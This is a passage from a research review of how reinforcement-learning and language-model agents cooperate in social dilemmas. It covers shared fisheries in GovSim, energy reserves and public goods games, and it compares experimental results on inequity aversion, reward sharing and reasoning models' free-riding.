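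Selfish agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of only guilt-averse agents did well, and two of the five agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste. Cleaning was the quickest way to reduce guilt because it produced apples for everyone else. Envy did not help because fining someone for staying in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough because it fined the others when they overharvested. But the fines wiped out a large part of the group's gain, so the policy looked far better when Hughes and colleagues counted only apples than when they also subtracted the fines.

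The damage from overharvesting comes late, whereas the guilt and envy signals arrive while one agent is pulling ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals, the benefits disappeared. In these games, inequity aversion therefore works partly as an early warning to agents that learn poorly from distant consequences. It is unclear how much of it an agent with better foresight would need.

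Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilt-averse agents are also easy to exploit. These agents cooperate only when they make up most of the group. The rising thresholds on the lake suggest that this is because each neighbour that overfishes weakens the others' reason to hold back.

Envy can also reduce inequality without helping anyone. In a small two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that took away a richer player's apples even though they gained none. In a similar test, guilt-averse agents gave away apples they could have eaten.

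### Choosing a target for the division of rewards

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how much weight a person puts on other people's outcomes relative to their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an angle that describes how an agent's reward compares with the average reward of the others:

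θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and a weight k determines what it loses by missing the target:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − k × |θ* − θᵢ|

McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic.

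In the lake example, the 45° target has a weakness: agents also meet it when they all overfish equally. If everyone takes 10 tons, each agent's angle is 45°. An agent that alone takes 11 lowers its angle to 43.6°, which is further from both 45° and 90°, so prosocial and altruistic agents have some reason not to. But if the other four take 11 and the agent stays at 10, its angle is 46.5°. A prosocial agent can then return to 45° by overfishing too, while an altruistic agent still has a reason to hold back.

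The experiments support this. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, drawing a new group of five for each game. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never regrew once agents had emptied it. The researchers gave every agent in some populations the same target, and in others they drew the targets from a distribution around a chosen mean.

| Population | HarvestPatch, total reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
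|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Prosocial populations did little better than selfish ones in HarvestPatch, and in Cleanup they earned almost nothing. Besides the design of the target, the weight k may have contributed to these results. McKee and colleagues chose k in trials with altruistic agents, and a different value might have suited prosocial agents better.

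Altruistic populations earned much more reward, but a few agents collected most of it. Some agents have to eat the apples even if every agent prefers the others to have them. A few agents took this role, against the preference their designers had given them, while most supported the group. Agents kept the same roles whichever others they played with, which meant that many of the altruists had learned a fixed job instead of a policy that responded to the group's needs.

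The mixed populations with a mean of 75° shared their rewards more equally, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much as the altruists. Agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch, kept further away from other pickers and cleaned more. They also went to clean before the apples ran out.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity with much of this success. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage over the altruists could come from a more moderate target as well as from variety. At 45°, the only mean for which they trained both kinds of population, mixing made little difference to either total. In HarvestPatch, more varied populations did somewhat better when the mean was already high, but there was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup. The results do show that a target that works for an individual can fail when everybody has it.

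### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

All of these designs add something to an agent's reward inside the training program, where the extra costs nobody anything. Independent agents with different owners have no obvious reason to adopt such preferences. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, consider agents that actually hand over part of what they earn. In the simplest version, which they call reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

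R′ᵢ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of Rⱼ over all other agents j)

They measure a dilemma by its self-interest level, the largest s at which cooperation is still an agent's best choice whatever the others do. When the level is high, a small exchange of rewards is enough to make cooperation the best choice. The level can't fall below 1/n, because at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total reward and gains whenever the total rises.

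In a two-player example, each player can either take 1 unit for itself or give 3 units to the other. If each keeps a share s of what it earns and passes the rest to the other, taking is worth s to a player and giving is worth 3(1 − s). The two are equal at s = 0.75, so the players resolve the dilemma by exchanging a quarter of their rewards.

For the lake, the same calculation gives a level of 2/n, or 0.4 with five agents. Each agent keeps 40% of its catch and gives 15% to each of the others, the same ratio of 0.375 as before. If all five take 10 tons, each ends up with 20 over two months. If one takes 11 instead, it catches 20.6 in total and the others catch 19.6 each. After the exchange it has 0.4 × 20.6 + 0.15 × 78.4 = 20 tons, so it gains nothing from the extra ton, and holding back is no longer a sacrifice. Without the exchange, all five would overfish and end up with 19 tons each instead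 of 20. But with a hundred agents, each could keep only 2% of its catch.

Equal exchange can make agents give away more reward than necessary when each affects only some of the others. Suppose players sit in a ring and each can help only the next one, with the same payoffs of 1 and 3. With ten players, each can keep just 25% of its reward under equal exchange. If each instead shares its reward only with the player who helps it, it can keep 75%, however large the ring is. This would not help on the lake, because every agent's overfishing harms all the others equally.

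Willis and colleagues give a method for finding the best transfers in any such game, but the method has to consider every combination of choices. Each extra player roughly tripled the computing time, which reached 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop.

The solution also requires that everyone value the same currency, act rationally and be able to make a binding agreement, which leaves open who enforces the contract. In some games, an agent does better not to sign if it expects the others to give way regardless. The method does not account for whether the final division is fair.

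Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the self-interest level for agents that learn by trial and reward in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents selfishly, starting with one and adding more up to seven, and then made them exchange increasing shares of their rewards. The selfish training made the test harder because the agents had to unlearn overharvesting.

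In Commons Harvest, another apple game, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard going, but groups of five to seven destroyed it. Groups of seven collected an average of 295 apples when each agent kept 33% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. Keeping only 25% or 22% brought no further improvement. In a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the level was between 25% and 29%. The level for a seven-agent lake would be 2/7, also about 29%, but the games differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence.

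Training at these levels worked better than giving everyone an equal share of the team's reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions still noticeably affect their own reward, which fits OpenAI's reason for starting with low team spirit. The successful groups were still far from perfect. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected less than one trained agent could alone, so with full sharing they would all have earned more if six had stood idle. In one Cleanup run, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so all its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

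In a third game, agents could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which rewarded everyone. Eating either kind made more of that kind grow. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because even a selfish agent would have done best by eating green mushrooms, since it would also be rewarded when others ate the new ones. Agents that began training in the full group never learned this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Their apparent selfishness came from a failure to connect actions with delayed benefits. Agents that first trained in smaller groups did learn to eat green mushrooms, and making them share rewards brought no further improvement.

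### Training language models for cooperation

Unlike these networks, language models have already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and cooperation before any such training begins. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that began with cooperative tendencies still became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards, and could exploit even advanced models.

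As a remedy, that work adapted a method called Advantage Alignment instead of using a group reward. In this method, a learner takes into account that its partner is also learning and will respond to how it is treated. In three two-player dilemmas, including one that players could solve well only by talking, the trained models earned more together and still resisted greedy partners. This improves on the guilt-averse agents of 2018, which cooperated but were easy to exploit. However, it is much easier to work out who caused a bad result with two players than in a group of five or seven.

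Social value orientation has also reappeared in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which conditions language models on the measure in a sequential social dilemma. One aim is to imitate people better, since models tend to understate how much human responses vary. McKee and colleagues instead looked for populations that perform well.

*Social Priors* (2026) takes existing models, fine-tunes them (trains them further) to be more prosocial or more antisocial, and tests them in a fishing game that lasts up to 12 months. Groups of prosocial models lasted substantially longer than groups of antisocial ones, but they reached the final month in only 6 of 15 runs. When a single prosocial model joined four reference agents that could already sustain the fish stock, 14 of 15 groups reached the final month. The fine-tuned models sometimes failed to answer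 in the format the simulation required, so part of the prosocial groups' poor record may be due to formatting errors rather than choosing to overfish.

A single antisocial model did far more damage. In the first month it took 23.3 tons on average, while each of its four neighbours took 10. If the lake had held 100 tons and the remaining fish had doubled, as in GovSim, about 37 tons would have been left and the next month's stock would have been 73. The whole group could then have taken no more than about 37 tons without shrinking the stock further. The four restrained agents would have had to give up part of their catch to repair damage they had not caused, and the antisocial model could still have taken more.

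## How language-model agents use a shared renewable resource

Most language models that share a resource will not have been trained specifically for it. But their training data includes a great deal about overfishing and fairness, so they might avoid overfishing a shared lake once someone explains the rules. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim to test this.

### A month in GovSim

In a self-play test, five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 months. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to take, and the program carries out all five decisions at once. It then publishes each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language. After the discussion, the remaining stock doubles unless the resource has collapsed.

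The game comes in three versions. In the first, the agents fish a lake. In the second, they are shepherds who decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the third, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. The arithmetic is the same in all three, and the instructions explain it without urging the agents to be generous or greedy.

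The five agents make their first harvest before they can talk to each other, so if each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty before any of them can propose a limit.

### Which models kept the resource alive

Each model played every version five times, which makes 15 runs.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 55% |
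| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 17 to 20% |

These scores are out of date, since even the best of these models is from 2024. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model, and each model passed or failed as it had before. They added DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, which lasted 12 months in every run and caught 99.5% of the maximum possible.

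Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. To test this, they gave each model sets of 150 short problems. In one set, the model had to choose a sustainable harvest on its own, and no model managed this more than 30% of the time. Differences in accuracy on this set accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. That figure is less precise than it sounds because most models depleted the resource almost at once, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between a few models that could do the task and many that could not.

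The link between reasoning ability and sustainable harvesting is weaker in newer models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, on a similar shared pool and on related reasoning problems. GPT-4o and o3 did well on both. But GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini depleted the pool sooner, even though they answered several kinds of problem almost perfectly. A model that can calculate the sustainable harvest may still fail to use the answer when it decides how much to take.

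### What conversation adds

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, over-use rose by 22%. With discussion, agents in most conversations agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. About 54% of their remarks were negotiation, 45% were information, and 1% were excuses and punishment. GPT-4-turbo sorted the remarks and agreed with a human reader on 72 out of 100. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject rather than arguing for a larger share.

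Conversation can also sometimes persuade a selfish newcomer to take less. When one joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average catch fell by almost half. But in one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others objected.

Curvo and colleagues found similar limits when they mixed models. In groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons of fish in the first month, then agreed to take 10 if the others did the same. These groups lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted that long. With three or four, the fish stock collapsed in the first or second month.

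The first harvest explains much of this pattern. If each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10 tons and each GPT-4o-mini takes 20, the stock grows back to 80 tons with one GPT-4o-mini in the group, 60 with two, and 40 with three. By the time the agents can talk, groups with more overfishers have little stock left to save. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average, so good partners were not always enough to prevent collapse.

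### "What if everybody did that?"

Universalisation means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues applied the idea by adding one sentence to each agent's memory: if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. With this addition, groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent caught an average of 29 more units.

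The lake example shows why the question can change an agent's decision. An agent that asks what it would gain by taking an eleventh ton while its neighbours stay at 10 finds that it would end up 0.6 tons ahead. If it instead asks what happens when all five take 11, it finds a loss, with 19 tons instead of 20. The agent's goals don't have to change for this to work, since even a completely selfish agent would see the loss when its own catch is part of the comparison.

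In self-play, asking "what if everyone did this?" also gives a reasonable forecast of what the other agents will do. Five copies of one model with the same information tend to act alike, so if one finds a reason to take 11 tons, the others probably will too. The forecast is less reliable in a mixed group, where an agent that holds back after considering what would happen if everyone overfished has no assurance that the others have considered it too.

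People also reason this way. Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that even children's moral judgments fit the logic of the question, according to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026). It is less clear whether current models can apply the question consistently. The Centre also cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues, in which four frontier models changed a moral judgment in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The study did not test harvests, but an agent that weighs the group's interests differently depending on where they appear in its prompt would not reliably protect a shared resource such as a lake.

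There is a more basic problem with the evidence from GovSim. The added sentence gives the agents the sustainable amount, which is exactly what the weaker models had trouble working out. Curvo and colleagues' results suggest that this number did much of the work:

| Model on the lake | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Catch per agent without it | Catch per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
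| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |

GPT-4o already kept the lake going for the full year, so it hardly needed a moral reason to take less. It had been taking less than the lake could sustain, and when given the sustainable amount, it took 63% more. GPT-4o-mini caught exactly 120 tons per agent, or 10 a month, which is what agents would catch if they simply took the amount they had read. A fair test of universalisation would need one group given only the sustainable amount and another given only the question of what would happen if everyone did the same.

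In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could not talk to each other and were not told how much they could sustainably harvest. When the prompt asked each agent to reason and choose the most useful action, the resource lasted 27% of the year on average. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that raised the average only to 32%, and a more elaborate form of prediction lowered it to 16%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

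Yuan and colleagues' own prompt has each agent first work out whether everyone draws on the same stock, and whether what one takes leaves less for the rest. The agent then derives a division that all the agents could reach in the same way, and takes its own share. With this prompt, the resource lasted 85% of the year on average, and 99% on the lake. This seems to work for much the same reason as universalisation. The agent chooses a rule for everyone instead of predicting its neighbours' choices, treating them as fixed and looking for its best reply. However, the prompt already supplies most of the solution, because it instructs agents to split a contested resource into separate shares. When they removed the part about who owns what, the agents often divided the whole stock instead of the amount it could regrow, and the average fell to 58%.

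Changing the story can also have a large effect. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house that fills with rubbish, and the agents have to give up something of their own to clear it. They report that the mathematics is the same. Eight of eleven models got through every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishing version. The agents also began to discuss taking turns, which they never did on the lake. Weak arithmetic therefore can't be the whole reason for the collapses on the lake. Each model had only three to five runs, but the result suggests that models have absorbed human habits about chores that they don't apply to fishing quotas.

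### Newer models on the same lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* includes runs of the fishing game with models from 2025 and 2026. The agents could talk but could not make binding rules. The lake did not shrink in these runs, so it could easily supply the 7 tons a month that each agent needed. An agent that fell short and had no savings to cover the gap dropped out permanently.

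| Model | Runs of five in which all agents lasted 12 months | Average months before the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2.6 |

All five agents survived in 21 of the 40 runs. This success rate looks similar to GPT-4o's in 2024, but the two can't be compared directly because the newer test counts a run as a failure if even one agent drops out. Stating a monthly need may also have given the agents a useful target.

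Groups now fail differently. In 2024, a single agent often took more than the whole group could sustainably catch. In the newer runs, this happened in at most about 1% of harvests. In Claude Haiku 4.5 groups, each agent's catch was fairly moderate, but the combined catch exceeded the sustainable total every month.

Mistral Large 3 had the opposite problem. Its groups never overfished, and the lake lasted the full year in every run. But on average, more than three of the five agents dropped out because they had not caught enough for themselves, even though the lake had plenty of fish for everyone. These groups would score well if they were measured only on sustainability.

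GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record also looks less impressive on closer inspection. Its groups caught exactly 70% of the possible maximum with no inequality, which is the result when five agents each take 7 tons every month. The agents may have worked out that this was safe, or they may just have taken what they needed, which happened to be less than the lake could replace. A test with a scarcer resource would distinguish between these explanations.

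### Draining an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested what agents do when their needs exceed what the resource can replace. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played electricity users who also generate power. Each had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day, needed 10 kWh at night and owned a battery. Even if an agent stored its whole surplus, it was normally 2.75 kWh short each night. Together, the four agents needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which held at most 60 kWh and started half full.

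In each round, an agent decides how much of its surplus to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request at night and how much of its own demand (up to 3 kWh) to switch off. If the agents request more than the reserve contains, each gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the rest.

The prompt instructs each agent to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasts. It contains no instruction to cooperate, but it includes a warning that heavy draws on the reserve will reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself. The agents can see the reserve's current level and next inflow. They cannot exchange messages or see one another's past choices, and they are not told that the run will end after 24 rounds.

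In the main experiment, the researchers varied only how quickly the reserve refilled and ran each setting ten times per model. The last three columns below show the reserve gap, the average percentage by which the reserve was below its most productive level.

| Demand ÷ peak regrowth | Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
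| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 13 | 24 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 39 | 46 | 58 |

All three models preserved the reserve while regrowth could cover their needs, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When needs exceeded regrowth by even 10%, every model let the reserve run down. At 20%, the reserve fell on average below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and it became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. As a result, the agents had to buy power from the grid, over 93% of it in the second half of the run.

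During the first 12 rounds at this level of scarcity, requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. Greed could explain this, but so could agents requesting only what they need. Batteries start with some charge, so the four agents together lack only 1 kWh on the first night. If each agent requests exactly the 2.75 kWh it lacks on every later night, requests average 1.11 times peak regrowth and the reserve is practically empty in round 14, ignoring wear. Grok's requests averaged 1.11, and its groups emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. Its agents apparently asked for what they needed each night and did not adjust as the reserve fell.

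GPT's agents requested less on average (1.04) than Gemini's (1.48). Under the rules, Gemini's agents could request that much only by storing less of their own surplus, and they may have stored less because they gave some of it to the reserve. Their higher requests are therefore weak evidence that they were greedier.

### A failure of prudence

To hold the reserve at its most productive level when demand was 20% above peak regrowth, the four agents had to cut their requests by 1.83 kWh a night, or 0.46 kWh each, which was less than a sixth of their flexible demand. Over the whole run, each agent would have gone without about 11 kWh, compared with about 27 kWh if all four took their full need until the reserve was gone, again leaving aside wear. An equal cut would therefore have left every agent better off without requiring a sacrifice from anyone, so these groups failed at prudence.

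The social-planner and open-access benchmarks support this reading, since both preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95. Grok's reserve gap is close to that of less patient selfish agents, with a discount factor of 0.90. But that much impatience doesn't explain the results of an additional test, in which the reserve refilled faster and needs rose to keep demand at 1.2 times peak regrowth. In that test, these selfish agents left a gap of only 19%, while the three models left gaps of between 63 and 72%.

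The case for restraint is less clear for a single agent than for the group. In the main version of the game, if three agents make the cut and the fourth does not, the fourth keeps 0.46 kWh a night that it would otherwise have given up, and the reserve still lasts more than 30 nights, longer than the experiment. If only one agent makes the cut, it delays the collapse by about three nights and gives up roughly as much power as it gets back. Restraint is prudent for an agent that is patient and has some reason to expect restraint from the others. These agents had no way to give each other such a reason. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same result.

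The lack of communication may therefore account for part of the failure, but probably not all of it. Yuan and colleagues' agents kept the lake going almost to the end without communicating, once their prompt led them to look for a shared division. And GPT-5.4 Mini failed on a shrinking lake even though its agents could talk. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* includes a version in which the lake's capacity falls to 65 tons, so the five agents eventually need about 8% more than it can replace. Fish from the early, plentiful months could in principle make up the difference, but GPT-5.4 Mini's groups ended the game after eight months in all five runs. Holding back was riskier there than on the energy reserve, since an agent without savings that caught less than 7 tons would drop out. Still, the model behaved much the same in both games, preserving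 the resource when its needs were within the sustainable limit and otherwise draining it.

Model size explains these results less well than it first appears. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are the small, cheap versions in their families, but Grok-4.3, which isn't labeled as one, drained the reserve soonest. On the lake that shrank to 65 tons, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3 never kept all five agents in the game, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash did in two of five runs. Neither study tested the largest models of 2026, which might plan further ahead.

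High reasoning effort helped only one of the models. With demand at 1.2 times peak regrowth, it cut Gemini's reserve gap from 46% to 10%. GPT's gap rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Grok's stayed at 58%. Gemini's average reserve was still below its most productive level.

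## Whether better reasoning makes agents contribute less

An agent that thought further ahead had some reason to take less from the energy reserve. In a public goods game, however, an agent that thinks harder may discover that it gets back less than it contributes. Since 2025, several studies have reported that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contribute less than models that answer directly.

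### A choice between two sets of rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the members share it equally. In one group, members can then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token gives the recipient one token if used as a reward, or takes three from them if used as a punishment. The other group has no sanctions.

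If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or 0.23, of each token it contributes. Including the tokens for sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everybody contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so none can build a reputation.

| Model | Share of tokens contributed | Choices of the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
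|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 39.8 |

All four models that answer directly contributed more than any reasoning model. The two o1 models averaged 37%, and the three settings of o3-mini averaged 55%. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, the opposite of what the headline result suggests. This is weak evidence, because o3-mini's high setting and o1-preview each had only one run.

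Contributions are also a poor guide to how much a group earned. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round but ended up with 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. The agents lost the difference by punishing each other, since each punishment token destroys four tokens in total. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned the most, although Llama contributed far more.

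### What the written explanations can show

The agents were prompted to justify each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 categories. The cooperative models argued for cooperation in 92% of the justifications for their contributions, compared with 28% for o1-mini, whose contributions fell over the game. o1-mini appealed to equilibrium play in 36% of its justifications and to free-riding in 28%. In one, it wrote that without sanctions "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

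These explanations don't prove that reasoning caused the free-riding. They are part of the answer that o1-mini writes after reasoning that OpenAI does not show users. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also grouped the models by behaviour before comparing their explanations, so the free-riding group would be expected to give reasons for free-riding. Each agent could read its own explanations from the previous five rounds, so an early remark about free-riding could influence many later ones.

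The cooperative models mentioned their own payoffs more often than o1-mini did, so concern for its own payoff was not what set o1-mini apart. Llama justified contributing 20 tokens by arguing that this would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. That is wrong unless the other agents respond with rewards or larger contributions, so some of Llama's cooperation may come from a mistake.

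A better test varies how much the same model reasons. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o in a one-shot game where four players each had 100 points and contributions to the pool were doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by 58%. The prompt did not ask it to maximise its earnings. GPT-4o generated the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

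They also compared four pairs of models in the same game:

| Answers directly | Contributions in 100 trials | Reasons first | Contributions in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

The drop was smallest for Claude, the only pair that compared the same model with its reasoning on and off. In the other pairs, the reasoning model had also been trained differently, which may account for part of the drop. When GPT-4o and o1 played repeatedly in mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

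Switching reasoning off does not make a model reliably cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, without explicit reasoning, contributed almost every time in a public goods game, whether they remembered 80 earlier rounds or none. But in two other games, the results without reasoning varied widely from run to run. Steady contributions also do not prove good judgement, since most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed to prevent a disaster that could not happen.

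### Hundreds of agents that cannot recognise each other

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models for whole strategies instead of single moves. Each model described its strategies in words and then turned them into short programs. For most models, the researchers collected 512 strategies written with a "collective" attitude and 512 with an "exploitative" one. The programs take little compute to run, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256. A strategy can respond to how many others cooperated, but it can't communicate with them or punish a particular free-rider.

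Each game lasts 20 rounds and offers two choices per round:

- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool that doubles.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group pays one. The group does best when exactly half pay.
- In the common-pool game, a player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. The stock recovers fully if everyone is restrained, and it is gone after one round if nobody is.

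As on the lake, overharvesting is more tempting in a larger group. In a group of four, one player who doubles its harvest reduces the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 256, the stock falls by only 0.2%, while the player's immediate gain is the same.

Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. In the common-pool game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most strategies were collective. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, older models without built-in reasoning, did better in these groups.

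Part of this difference comes from how closely each model followed instructions. Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whether it was asked to be collective or exploitative, so its groups did better partly because it ignored the request to exploit others. Claude followed both requests closely. Its exploitative groups earned the minimum in the public goods game, but in the common-pool game it was the only model whose fully collective groups got the best possible result at every group size. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, kept welfare high in the public goods game even when every strategy was exploitative.

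GPT-5 Mini did badly in larger collective-risk groups for a different reason. Some of its strategies assumed that players would take turns based on their player numbers, although the prompt had ruled this out, and stopped cooperating when others missed their turn. A more selfish model might have avoided this coordination failure.

The researchers also simulated users who each choose a model and an attitude. Each user compares earnings with a random other user and is more likely to copy that user's choices if they earned more. A later set of simulations used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, with "selfish" as the alternative to "collective". The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best.

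| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish strategies usually earn more than collective ones in the same group. Collective strategies can still spread if some groups use only them, because those groups earn a lot and other users copy them. If half of all users choose collective strategies, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so users almost never see full cooperation succeed. This effect doesn't depend on models getting better at reasoning, but it does assume that users care only about earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning rather than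 a forecast.

### When more sophisticated agents overload a resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies a resource that can serve only a limited number of agents at once, such as a few charging points shared by several electric cars. Seven agents each decide whether to try for access or hold back. If demand is within capacity, the agents that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If demand exceeds capacity, the system overloads and the scores are reversed.

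In the simplest population, each agent randomly decides whether to try to claim the resource, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. More sophisticated agents use small language models to forecast demand, and each has a disposition to follow its forecast or do the opposite. In the most advanced populations, agents use different models, adjust their dispositions in response to results and can form factions with similar agents.

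These factions explain why the results depend on the ratio of capacity to population. The agents usually split into two opposing factions of three, with one agent left over. When one faction tries for access, the other tends to hold back, so demand is often three or four, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four. The advantage therefore switches at a ratio of about one half, where a faction of half the agents first fits within capacity.

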